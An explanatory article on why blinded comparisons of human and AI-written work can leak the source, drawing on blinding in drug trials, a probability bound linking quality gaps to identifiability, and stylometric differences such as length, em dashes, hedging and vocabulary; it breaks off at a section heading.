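# Why blinded comparisons between humans and AI models fail when quality reveals the source

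## What blinding is meant to do in a comparison of human and model work

In a blinded comparison, people judge work without knowing who or what produced it. Researchers use these comparisons to find out how well an AI model does something that people also do. A person and a model answer the same question, someone removes the names, and raters judge how good each answer is. Many claims that a model matches or beats professionals are based on such tests. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from a great deal of text to write replies to users' messages.

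Much of the thinking about blinding comes from medical trials, where it keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug and who got the placebo. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, traces the practice to Benjamin Franklin. He showed that mesmerism, an eighteenth-century healing technique, was a sham by blindfolding people so they could not know when he was applying it. The commentary defines blinding as withholding information about the treatments from people whom that information might influence. In a comparison of human and model texts, this means withholding each text's source from the raters.

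### How a comparison runs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, is a typical case. It collected tasks from 44 occupations. Each task paired a request, often with reference files, with the spreadsheet, slide deck or other work that a professional had produced for it. Models worked from the same request and files. The researchers removed the models' names from the filenames and gave the unlabelled work to other experts in the same occupation, who ranked it and wrote out their reasons. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. Each model produced three samples per task and three experts judged each sample, which made nine comparisons. The researchers used these to calculate a win rate, which is how often the experts ranked the model's work above the human's.

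A careful design also shuffles the order in which the texts appear. Otherwise, a rater who works out that the model's answer always comes second can identify the source of every text in the study. Fixed codes carry a similar risk. The CONSORT commentary warns that if a trial uses "A" for one group and "B" for the other throughout, revealing one participant's group can reveal everyone's.

Researchers can hide more than the source. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems in which psychiatrists read transcripts labeled only with random codes. They did not know the hypothesis, which system the researchers expected to do better, or that the transcripts came in pairs from the same scenario. The study also excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous 24 months, because they might have firm expectations.

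Raters either score each text by itself on a scale or see two texts side by side and choose the better one. Choosing is easier than deciding whether an essay deserves a six or a seven. But it also lets raters compare the two styles directly, and a rater who knows that a human wrote one text and a model wrote the other only has to decide which is which.

### Three formats and their questions

Blinded comparisons come in three formats, which look alike on the page and ask raters for different things.

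A **human baseline** measures how well people do a task so that a model's performance can be compared with theirs. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that a fair baseline gives people and models the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and access to tools. They propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas GDPval compared its models with experienced professionals, so "human level" can mean quite different things in different studies. A baseline needs blinded raters when someone has to judge how good an answer is, but not when answers can be checked against a key.

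In a **Turing-style test**, a judge tries to identify the machine. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and questions them to find out which is which. Turing then replaces the man with a machine. The answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that tone of voice cannot help the interrogator. Turing wanted these conditions to make some differences irrelevant, so that a machine would not lose because it had no face.

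Modern versions keep this plan. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a model at the same time on a split screen. The interrogator then said which one they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), judges worked without talking to anyone. They read a short story and two answers to a question about it, one from a human and one from an AI, in either order. Some judges had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. All of them rated their confidence from 1 to 100 and explained what had seemed human or AI-like.

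In a **preference evaluation**, raters choose the answer they prefer. The best-known public example is Arena, a website that ranks AI models by the votes of its users. As Arena's *How It Works* explains, a user types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the models' names appear only after the user votes for the better reply. Votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Both replies come from models, so the site conceals which model wrote which. The same procedure works when a human writes one of the replies.

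The formats can overlap. GDPval, for example, measures models against a human baseline by asking experts which output they prefer. For blinding, the format matters less than the role of the source guess, which is the rater's belief, right or wrong, about whether a person or a model wrote the text. In a Turing-style test, the guess is the measurement, so researchers want the judge to use every available clue except those they have chosen to exclude, such as voice and appearance. Raters in a human baseline or preference evaluation are not asked to guess the source, and if they do so anyway, the guess can bias their answers to the question they were asked. A model that habitually names itself would therefore produce valid data in a Turing-style test but spoil a preference evaluation.

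### Why raters should not know

People read a text differently when they think they know where it came from. A rater who believes that models make things up may check the model's answer for errors but accept the human's without checking. Another may forgive a model's mistake because they are impressed that a machine can write at all. In both cases, the score depends on the rater's beliefs about the source as well as the text. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024) recommends blinding to reduce such bias and compare models with human experts objectively.

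The risk of bias grows with the room for judgement. The CONSORT commentary says that blinding matters a great deal when the outcome is pain, but is unlikely to matter for the person recording deaths from any cause. Checking a sum also leaves little room for judgement, but most of the work that people now want to compare (reports, diagnoses with reasons, stories, lesson plans) is closer to a letter of advice, which has to be judged much as pain does. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) points out that even apparently objective outcomes may involve interpretation, such as reading a heart tracing for signs of a heart attack. Someone who counts the errors in a legal memo must likewise decide what an error is.

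Blinding should spread the effects of expectation equally over the groups being compared, in the terms that Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) use for drug trials in *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*. It does not change raters' opinions of AI. A rater who dislikes AI and suspects that a model wrote every text will mark down human and model work alike, and the difference between the two will remain. The comparison becomes biased when raters suspect one side more often than the other.

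### Removing a label and preventing a guess

In a study's methods, "blinded" usually means only that the names were removed from the texts, so readers may still be able to work out the source.

Medical researchers have long dealt with this gap. Monaghan and colleagues distinguish formal unblinding, in which someone reveals a patient's treatment under rules set in advance, from cases where patients suspect their treatment because of subtle clues such as side effects. To limit such clues, drug companies make the placebo look and taste like the drug. Hiding the allocation list would achieve little if one pill were bitter and the other sweet, so the CONSORT commentary asks researchers to report how similar the treatments were as well as who was blind to them. Szigeti and colleagues argue that a trial with a placebo group may still fail to be placebo-controlled if the patients know which group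 they are in.

GDPval removed the labels but did no matching of this kind. Patwardhan and colleagues left the style and content of each piece unchanged to preserve the samples. They warn that experts may still have inferred the source of a piece, since some models had recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The psychiatric study also removed formatting markers, turn counts and response-length data, but a psychiatrist reading the transcripts could still see roughly how long the replies were.

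A text is much harder to disguise than a pill. A pill's colour has nothing to do with its effect, so the manufacturer can change the colour without changing the drug. But raters judge a text by reading its words, and those same words may reveal its source.

### Style cues, quality cues and mixed cues

Clues to a text's source differ in how they relate to its quality. A *style cue* suggests the source without affecting how good the text is. A *quality cue* suggests the source because it makes the text better or worse. A *mixed cue* suggests the source partly through its effect on quality and partly through features that don't affect quality.

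Suppose a person and a model both explain why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The two answers below are invented, with the cues marked.

> **Answer A.** The fridge dries it out *(quality cue: wrong main cause)* so it goes hard... *(style cue: trailing dots)* Freeze what you won't eat. *(mixed cue: very short)*
>
> **Answer B.** Bread goes stale mainly because its starch forms crystals again after baking — *(style cue: long dash)* and this happens fastest just above freezing. *(quality cue: right cause)* The exact speed may depend on the recipe. *(mixed cue: hedging)* What to do: *(mixed cue: structure under a heading)*
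>
> - Keep the loaf at room temperature for a day or two.
> - Freeze the rest.

Many readers would guess that a person wrote A and a model wrote B. The dots and the dash might be enough for that guess, and an editor could swap them without making either answer more or less useful. But B's explanation of the starch is correct and A's remark about drying is not, so a rater ought to prefer B on this point. If the same rater also thinks "a model would know that", the explanation is both a reason to prefer B and a hint about its source, and nobody can remove the hint without making B less correct.

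Length, hedging and layout are harder to classify. The warning about recipes is useful if the recipe affects the reader's loaf, and padding otherwise. The list helps someone who is baking but is fussy for someone who only wanted to know why. Raters can reasonably disagree about whether these features are merits or mannerisms, so there is no neutral way to decide how much of a mixed cue a fair comparison should remove.

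Unblinding in drug trials is a close parallel. Szigeti and colleagues call it "malicious" when, for instance, patients recognise the drug by its side effects and their hopes improve the results, and "benign" when patients guess correctly because their health has noticeably improved. Side effects are like style cues, and real improvement is like a quality cue. A correct guess alone doesn't show which kind of unblinding occurred, since a rater who picks out the model's answer may have spotted a dash or may have seen that one answer was right.

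### From a leak to a biased result

A leak does no harm by itself. Three things must all hold before it biases a comparison:

- The text is identifiable, meaning that someone who tried could guess its source more often than chance.
- The rater forms a source guess. A doctor checking two answers for dangerous advice may never wonder who wrote them.
- The guess changes the rating. A rater may be sure that a text came from a model and still give it the score that it would have had anyway.

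A little arithmetic shows how these links combine. Let *g* be the share of texts on which raters form a guess, and let *p* be the correct guess rate, the share of those guesses that are right. Let *b* be the number of points that a text gains when a rater takes it for human work instead of a model's. Where raters guess, they take a share *p* of the human texts for human, and a share 1 − *p* of the model texts. The human side therefore collects the bonus more often, by a margin of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the gap means the average human score minus the average model score, then

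observed gap = true gap + *g* × (2*p* − 1) × *b*

The second term is the bias. It is zero if raters never guess the source (*g* = 0), if their guesses are no better than chance (*p* = 0.5), or if their guesses don't affect their scores (*b* = 0). In an invented example, the model's answers are truly better by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Raters guess the source of half the texts, are right 80% of the time, and give one extra point to whatever they think is human. The bias is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3 points, so the study reports that the human answers were better by 0.1 points.

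If raters favour AI, *b* is negative and the error helps the model. A correct guess rate reliably below 50% is also a problem, because it means raters noticed a real difference between the sources but mistook each for the other. A Turing-style test needs only *p*, since that is the result the researchers want.

The formula simplifies by giving human and model texts the same correct guess rate and by treating a guess as yes or no, when a rater may have only a faint suspicion. It also adds the effect of the guess to the effect of the text, as the model of drug trials by Szigeti and colleagues does, though they caution that the two effects may not always add up. When one side is much better than the other, the assumption most likely to fail is that the true gap and the correct guess rate can vary independently, because quality cues link the two.

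## Why a difference in quality gives away the source

Researchers compare human and model work to find out whether one is better. If one is, the difference in quality can help a judge guess who wrote each text, even after someone has removed the names, dashes and headings. A short probability argument gives a minimum for how much this clue can help.

### The best possible guesser

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI text, describes a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether a text is drawn from everything that people might write or from everything that a model might write. A guesser who knows how likely each source is to produce any given text then has to name the source. The best rule is to pick whichever source was more likely to produce that text.

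How often this rule succeeds depends on how far the two lotteries differ. *Total variation distance*, or TV, measures the difference. Take any set of texts, such as all those with a bulleted list, and compare the chance that a model's text belongs to it with the chance that a human's does. TV is the largest difference that any set can produce. It is 0 when the lotteries are identical and 1 when they have no texts in common. The best guesser then achieves

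best correct guess rate = 1/2 + TV/2

The difference is largest for the set of texts that the model is more likely to write than humans are, and the best guesser attributes exactly these texts to the model. Suppose this set contains 70% of model texts and 40% of human texts, so TV is 0.3. The guesser correctly labels 70% of model texts and the 60% of human texts outside the set, for an average accuracy of 65%, or 1/2 + 0.3/2.

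### From a quality gap to a minimum guess rate

Now give each text a quality score between 0 and 1. Let *D* be the gap between the average score of the model's texts and the average score of the human ones, whichever is higher. A general inequality connects *D* to TV. As *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains, if any function gives every text a number from 0 to 1, its averages for two sources can differ by at most TV. That paper uses the inequality to limit what AI detectors can do, with the detector's output as the number. If the number is quality instead, the same inequality sets a minimum for TV:

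*D* ≤ TV, and so best correct guess rate ≥ 1/2 + *D*/2

To prove that *D* cannot exceed TV, suppose the model's texts are better on average. If *A*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) are the chances that the model and the human produce text *x*, and *q*(*x*) is its quality, then *D* is the sum of *q*(*x*) × [*A*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)] over all texts. Texts that the model is more likely to write add at most TV in total, because *q* is never more than 1. Texts that the human is more likely to write add nothing or subtract from the sum, so *D* cannot exceed TV. If the human texts are better, the same proof works with the two sources swapped.

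A guesser can reach this minimum using quality alone. Suppose the model's texts average 0.7 in quality and the human texts 0.5. For each text, the guesser draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "model" if the text's quality is higher. The guesser therefore answers "model" for 70% of the model's texts and 50% of the human texts. These answers are correct for 70% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 60% overall, which is 1/2 + 0.2/2.

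The best guesser does no better than a coin toss only if TV is 0, and then *D* must be 0 as well. Perfect concealment therefore requires human and model work to be equal in quality, but whether they are equal is what the study is meant to test.

Equal averages are not enough to hide the source, either. Suppose people always write middling answers that score 0.5, while half of the model's answers are perfect and the other half are useless. *D* is 0, but anyone who knows this pattern can identify the source of every text.

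The score does not have to measure true quality. When raters see one unlabelled text at a time, the average mark they would give it depends only on the text, so that mark, rescaled from 0 to 1, can replace *q*. If the two sources get different average marks, and the difference is too large to be chance, then the texts were identifiable, and the study cannot also claim that nobody could have told the sources apart. This holds even if prejudice about AI produced part of the difference, because only the text could have triggered that prejudice.

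Style cues can raise the best guess rate above this minimum, but removing them without changing the quality cannot lower the rate below it. Better models may not solve the problem. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* reviews an earlier result that detection gets harder as models improve and TV shrinks towards 0. That result describes models learning to write as people do. If a model goes on to write better than people, TV rises again, to at least *D*.

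For small gaps, though, the minimum is low. On a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of 0.2 points gives a minimum *D* of 0.02, so the best guesser might be right only 51% of the time.

### One text and sixteen texts

Researchers often express gaps in quality in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose the quality of human and model texts follows normal distributions with the same spread and averages 0.5 standard deviations apart. A guesser who judges by quality alone does best by attributing every text above the midpoint between the averages to the better source, and every text below it to the other. The midpoint is 0.25 standard deviations from each average, so about 60% of each source's texts fall on the correct side.

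One text is weak evidence because quality varies so much from text to text. The average quality of 16 independent texts varies only a quarter as much, since the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. The same gap of 0.5 standard deviations between the sources therefore equals two standard deviations of these averages. The midpoint is one standard deviation from each source's average, so a guesser who knows that all 16 texts have the same source is right about 84% of the time.

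| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Best guess from 1 text | From 4 texts | From 16 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 58% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 84% | 98% |

The effect does not depend on the bell curve. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) starts with any two sources whose total variation distance (TV) is even slightly above 0. One source must then produce some set of texts more often than the other does. A guesser can count how many texts in a batch belong to this set, and the counts for the two sources become easier to tell apart as the batch grows.

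A rater can only pool evidence in this way if they know which texts belong together. They know this when 16 essays all carry the code "System B", but not when the same essays arrive in random order, each with its own code, which is a good reason to use fresh codes. A single long piece of work can also contain many separate signs of quality. *Who Wrote This?* points out that extra text cannot hurt the best guesser, who could always ignore it. The professionals in GDPval, who compared whole spreadsheets and slide decks, had far more evidence than someone reading two paragraphs.

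### When raters choose between two answers

In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees one answer from each source and can compare them. With the same gap of 0.5 standard deviations, a rater who guesses that the better answer came from the better source is right about 64% of the time, compared with 60% when guessing the source of a single text.

A preference evaluation reports a figure of this kind directly. Suppose that 70% of raters' choices favour the model. A rater who assumes that models write better, and so names the preferred answer as the model's, will be right 70% of the time, while one who assumes that people write better will be right 30% of the time. Both raters read the same answers, preferred the same ones and noticed no style cues, so the 40-point difference in their correct guess rates comes entirely from what they believed about AI before the study.

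Now suppose that half the raters hold each belief. On average, they guess correctly 50% of the time, so the blind looks perfect, although every rater has used quality to assign a source to each answer. Their guesses can still bias the results. Say the raters also score the answers, and add a point to whichever they think came from the source they admire. Raters in both groups attribute the answer they prefer to that source, so the extra point goes to the preferred answer, which is the model's 70% of the time. This exaggerates the model's lead, even though the guesses are at chance and the panel as a whole favours neither source.

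### What a real rater may miss

All these minimums are for an ideal guesser. They show that the texts are identifiable, but they don't show that any rater identified them.

Unlike the ideal guesser, real raters don't know which source is better and have to rely on what they believe. An accountant who last tried a chatbot two years ago may be sure that the sloppier spreadsheet came from the AI model, and be wrong most of the time. A quality gap biases a study only if raters guess the source and let that guess affect their marks.

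The calculation also assumes that half the texts come from each source. If nine texts in ten were written by humans, a guesser could be right 90% of the time by always answering "human". *Who Wrote This?* sets aside texts that people and models write together, which have no single source.

Raters who cannot see the difference in quality will stay blind, but their ratings will be worthless, because their job is to notice which answer is better. Raters who can do that job can also use quality as a cue to the source. Doctors who can spot the sounder diagnosis, for example, need only a correct belief about which source is sounder to guess where it came from.

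In a Turing-style test, a difference in quality that reveals the source counts directly against the machine, so a model can lose by giving a better answer than people do. This has happened when judges evaluated moral reasoning.

### The argument from efficacy in medicine

Medical researchers met this problem in drug trials. Some had defined a double-blind trial as one in which patients, investigators and assessors remain unaware of the treatment throughout. The statistician Stephen Senn objected in *Turning a blind eye* (2004) that a successful trial ought to produce "unblinding through efficacy". If the drug works, patients who get much better will suspect that they had it, and their suspicion is a sign that the trial succeeded.

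This makes it hard to check a blind by asking people to guess. Sackett's 2007 commentary on randomised controlled trials, *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs*, cites two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of blinded trials had tested for blindness. According to the tests in these and a third review, blinding succeeded half the time or less. Sackett called such tests a "mug's game", because a guess at the end of a trial mixes up whether the blind failed with what the guesser expected the treatment to do.

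Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, retell Sackett's example of a trial of two drugs for preventing strokes, aspirin and sulfinpyrazone. The clinicians suspected that sulfinpyrazone would work better, so they assumed that the patients who did well had taken it. In fact, aspirin was more effective. The trial tested the drugs separately and together, with four possible treatments in all, and the clinicians guessed the treatment correctly less often than the one time in four expected by chance.

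In a simpler, invented case, 60% of patients do well on aspirin and 50% on sulfinpyrazone, and equal numbers take each. A clinician who attributes every good outcome to sulfinpyrazone and every bad one to aspirin guesses correctly for 50% of the sulfinpyrazone patients and 40% of the aspirin patients. The overall rate is 45%, or 1/2 − *D*/2, where *D* is the difference in outcomes. A clinician with the opposite hunch would be right 55% of the time. Someone who saw only these rates might conclude that the pills were well matched in the first case and slightly distinguishable in the second, even though the pills were the same in both.

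Douglas Altman, Kenneth Schulz and David Moher made a similar argument in a letter to the *BMJ*. They also wrote the *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010), which removed a request in the 2001 checklist that researchers who tested the success of blinding report how they did it. They cited Sackett's commentary, a lack of empirical evidence for such testing, and theoretical doubts about its validity. The request has not returned. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* repeats the objection that patients and carers often know how the patient fared, so a correct guess may reflect a sound assumption about the drug. It does ask researchers who run such tests to report the findings in full.

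Webster and colleagues think CONSORT was too quick to stop asking trials to report whether blinding had worked. They accept that a dramatically effective treatment will unblind people, and that a report of "failed" blinding could then make a good trial look untrustworthy. But they reply to Sackett that even mistaken hunches matter. People's beliefs about who got which drug can distort the results, even when those beliefs are wrong, but only if they differ between the groups. Asking people what they believe therefore helps a researcher judge whether this could have happened.

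The reply is right about the mistaken hunches. Clinicians who guess worse than chance still treat the two groups differently, but the bias runs the other way. The second half of the reply is less certain because, as with the evenly divided panel of raters, beliefs can balance on average while each person's belief still follows the outcome and exaggerates it.

The best evidence for asking participants to guess their treatment comes from trials in which the clue had nothing to do with the drug's benefits. Webster and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin C for the common cold in which the real pills tasted sour and the placebo sweet. Vitamin C appeared to help, but the researchers found no benefit among the patients who had stayed blinded. Similarly, one trial found that zinc shortened colds, but its blinding had failed, perhaps because zinc caused more side effects. Another trial, in which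 blinding succeeded, found that zinc did not shorten colds.

The vitamin C analysis is suggestive but not decisive. Some patients may have guessed correctly because their colds cleared up quickly, and leaving them out would remove real benefit along with the bias. Any later attempt to adjust ratings for guesses has the same problem.

Webster and colleagues recommend asking people why they guessed as they did, to distinguish unblinding by side effects from unblinding by real improvement. One patient may guess they are on the real antidepressant because they have a dry mouth, and another because they already feel much better. Both patients would count the same in the common numerical indices of blinding, which summarise how many people guessed correctly.

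### What patients in a 2026 trial went by

Ventorp, Asp and colleagues (2026) did ask, in *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, a trial of 85 people with depression who had largely lost the ability to feel pleasure. They randomly assigned the patients to nine weeks of either pramipexole, a drug for Parkinson's disease, or an identical-looking placebo. Patients' scores on a questionnaire about pleasure improved by about four points more on the drug than on placebo, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

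At the end of the trial, the patients guessed which pill they had taken or said they were unsure. On the drug, 43.9% were right, 36.6% guessed placebo and the rest were unsure. On placebo, 66.7% were right and 20.5% guessed the drug. The researchers compared the 43.9% with a chance rate of 50% and took this as support for effective blinding in the drug group. That comparison makes the blinding look more effective than it was, because it counts unsure patients as wrong guesses. Of the 33 patients on the drug who guessed, 18 (55%) were right. On placebo, 26 of the 34 who guessed (76%) were right.

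Patients' reasons were mostly about whether the treatment had worked. Of the 26 who correctly guessed placebo, 12 said they had not improved, and 8 said they had not improved and had few side effects. Of the 18 who correctly guessed the drug, 6 mentioned improvement, 5 mentioned both improvement and side effects, and 2 mentioned only side effects. Ten patients across the two groups had no recorded reason.

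Nausea was a stronger clue than improvement, but the patients hardly used it. About 60% of the drug group had nausea, compared with 14% of the placebo group. Someone who knew these figures and guessed "drug" for every patient with nausea and "placebo" for the rest would have been right about 73% of the time. Guessing from improvement alone would have been right about 62% of the time, assuming improvement was normally distributed and the groups differed by 0.62 standard deviations. The patients who guessed were right 66% of the time overall. They could have done better by relying on nausea, but they did not know how common it was in each group, and they had a firm idea of what an antidepressant is supposed to do.

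Ventorp and colleagues conclude that patients' guesses in such trials often reflect how well they feel they have responded, more than any systematic failure of the blind. They still list the lopsided guesses as a limitation, since a patient who suspects a placebo may report feeling worse. Patients' stated reasons for their guesses cannot rule out this effect of expectation. Someone who felt sick, decided that they were on the drug and then cheered up might sincerely give improvement as the reason. The published breakdown of reasons also covers only correct guesses, so it does not show whether the 15 patients who mistook the drug for placebo did so because it had not helped them. As a partial safeguard, the researchers measured movement with wearable sensors and brain activity with scans, which depend less on what patients report.

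Raters of texts can also give reasons for their guesses, and those reasons will raise the same doubts. But drug trials allow one check that text comparisons don't. A patient can see and taste a pill weeks before it has any effect, so a researcher who asks for guesses on the first day learns how well the pills match without interference from the results. The CONSORT commentary suggests testing for unblinding even earlier, before the trial starts. Raters of texts encounter style and quality together. The same sentence can contain a long dash and a correct explanation, so by the time raters have read enough to guess the source from the style, they have also begun to judge the quality.

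## The features that separate model text from human text

Stylometry measures writing style by counting features of a text. A computer can count one feature at a time over thousands of texts, which a rater can't do, so stylometry can show how far human and model texts differ.

### Comparing matched texts

Counting features fairly requires human and model texts that do the same job. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, began with 12,000 human texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first passage to six models and asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the results with the human author's second passage. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's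 Llama 3. Because the models sometimes refused or gave unusable answers, only 8,290 texts had a continuation from every model.

The researchers then counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, such as word length, passives and hedging phrases. A program that used only these counts could usually tell human text from one particular model's text with 93–98% accuracy. Human readers don't count these features, so they may be much less able to use the same differences to tell the texts apart.

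Style also varies between people and from page to page in one person's writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) allows for this by comparing a model's distance from human text with the usual difference between two consecutive human passages. For example, if human passages routinely differ by five commas a page, it means little that a model uses two more than people do.

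### Length and layout

Length is the easiest cue to measure. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human peer reviews of research papers averaged 155 words, while the averages for twelve models ranged from 194 to 516. The gap can be wider in conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to talk quiz takers into a particular answer and gave models the same task. The human persuaders wrote about 14 words per chat, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 70.

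A word limit removes most of the difference in length. For *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) asked ChatGPT for essays of about 500 words to compare with essays by British students. By their totals, the ChatGPT essays averaged 502 words and the student essays 538.

Layout, like length, is a mixed cue. Models often format their answers in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, but some use it much more than others. In *The Last Fingerprint*, the independent researcher Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted the markdown marks. GPT-4.1 produced 6.3 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 about one, and GPT-5.4 none. Freeburg gives no matching count for people, so these figures don't show how far models differ from human writers.

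The em dash is a purer style cue. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that most keyboards have no key for it, so a person often has to use it deliberately, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. Freeburg found 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1's essays, 9.1 in those of Claude Opus 4.6 and none in those of two Llama models. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so the highest human rate was above that of any of the models.

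### Register

The models that Reinhart and colleagues tested tended towards dense, noun-heavy prose. GPT-4o used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often as people did. It used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often. But it used one formal feature, the passive without a named agent, about half as often as people did.

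Model prose is also less personal. The students in Jiang and Hyland's comparison used "I" to refer to themselves 243 times, and ChatGPT did so once. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when models made only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56%.

There is less evidence about contractions. "Wouldn't" is on the list of the students' most frequent hedges, with nine uses, but not on ChatGPT's list. This fits the general pattern, but it is evidence from only one word.

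Contractions are a style cue. The first person is also a style cue in most factual writing, though an answer about someone's own experience may need it. Nominalizations are closer to a mixed cue, because a leaflet full of them is harder to read.

### Hedging and other markers of stance

Many people expect a model to hedge everything. Whether it does depends on the task and on what the researcher counts as a hedge.

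Jiang and Hyland compared 145 student essays on topics such as boxing and fox hunting with 145 by GPT-4. They searched for known markers of stance, including hedges ("perhaps"), boosters ("certainly") and attitude markers ("unfortunately"), and checked by hand that each one expressed stance. *Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) also reports fewer hedges from ChatGPT, but this is not independent confirmation because all five of the pair's studies use the same essays, according to Hyland's overview, *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy*.

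*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 magazine and web essays by experts, 75 by non-experts, and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds doubtful without stating a basis for the doubt. A stock phrase such as "remains an open question" can be performed hesitancy.

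*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared human answers to 3,027 personal advice questions with answers from eight models. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer used indirect language, and its labels for a sample agreed well with those of three human annotators. Liu and colleagues counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" in their quiz chats.

| Study | Task | Measure | People | Models |
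|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Hyland | Student essays | Hedges per 1,000 words | 21.3 | 7.5 |
| Bakhshi | Magazine-style essays | Genuine markers per sentence | 0.28 (experts), 0.18 (non-experts) | 0.24 |
| Bakhshi | Magazine-style essays | Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.06 (both groups) | 0.11 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal advice | Answers with indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| Liu and colleagues | Persuading quiz takers | Density of hedging words | Higher | Lower |

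Some of the conflict comes from how the studies measured hedging. Jiang and Hyland counted hedges per 1,000 words, while Cheng and colleagues marked whether each answer contained indirect language. A long answer has more chances to contain an indirect phrase, so a wordy model can score high on the second measure even if it hedges rarely for its length. Similarly, Claude's quiz chats were five times as long as the human ones, so a quiz taker may have read more hedges from Claude even though Claude used fewer per word.

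The definitions differ too. Cheng and colleagues count politeness and suggestion as hedging, as well as doubt. When someone asked how to be more positive, a person told them to list things they were grateful for every day, while GPT-4o offered "strategies that might help". That wording is tactful, and may not reflect any less confidence in the advice. In the student essays, the word "would" accounts for more than half of the gap between the students and ChatGPT. Without it, the students' rate falls from 21.3 to 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, and ChatGPT's from 7.5 to 7.2. Students writing about what would happen if Britain banned boxing use that word often, so part of the gap may reflect their preference for hypothetical arguments.

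ChatGPT's essays had fewer hedges than the students' essays, and also fewer boosters, which are words that add emphasis (3.1 per 1,000 words against 9.9). ChatGPT mostly made plain statements without marking how sure it was.

The instructions also matter. Jiang and Hyland asked for a persuasive style, and the persuaders in the quiz study were trying to win. Bakhshi's prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which probably led them to use more markers of genuine doubt than they otherwise would have. Bakhshi also used a language model to label the texts and did not formally check its labels against human ones, so the line between genuine and performed doubt is less certain than it appears from the figures.

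The evidence fits a rough rule that models hedge less per word than people when arguing a case but sound more tentative when giving personal advice. A rater who takes hedging as a sign of AI would therefore do well on advice but tend to mistake students' arguments for ChatGPT's.

### Rhythm and vocabulary

Many people also believe that models write sentences of even length, but an indirect test found no support for this. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a large conference on human-computer interaction. Use of words typical of AI spiked around 2024, but sentence lengths within papers stayed irregular. The test is indirect because the papers mix human and model writing in unknown proportions.

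Bakhshi divided essays into stretches of 50 words and measured how evenly rhetorical devices were spread over them, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The models averaged 0.75, the non-experts 0.70 and the experts 0.67. People tended to bunch their devices together more than the models did, perhaps where the argument needed them.

The models also used more groups of three parallel items (triplets), with 7.1 per essay against the experts' 3.7, and fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. The gap in triplets is 0.95 standard deviations. If the triplet counts followed normal distributions with the same spread, someone judging by triplets alone would guess the source of a single essay correctly about 68% of the time.

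Some words that models overuse are far more distinctive. In the texts that Reinhart and colleagues collected, GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate and in 23% of its passages. The word might pass unnoticed in a novel but looks odd in a news report or academic paper.

It is less clear whether models have a smaller vocabulary. A common measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, it was 0.73 for the human reviews and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models' reviews. But the models' reviews were longer, and the ratio falls with length because common words recur. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found that people used more varied words and phrases. In the essays Jiang and Hyland studied, however, ChatGPT used 7,164 different words in about 73,000, while the students used 6,975 in about 78,000. Novelists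 and undergraduates differ in how varied their vocabulary is, so words that models use unusually often are a safer cue.

### Typos, completeness and choice of ideas

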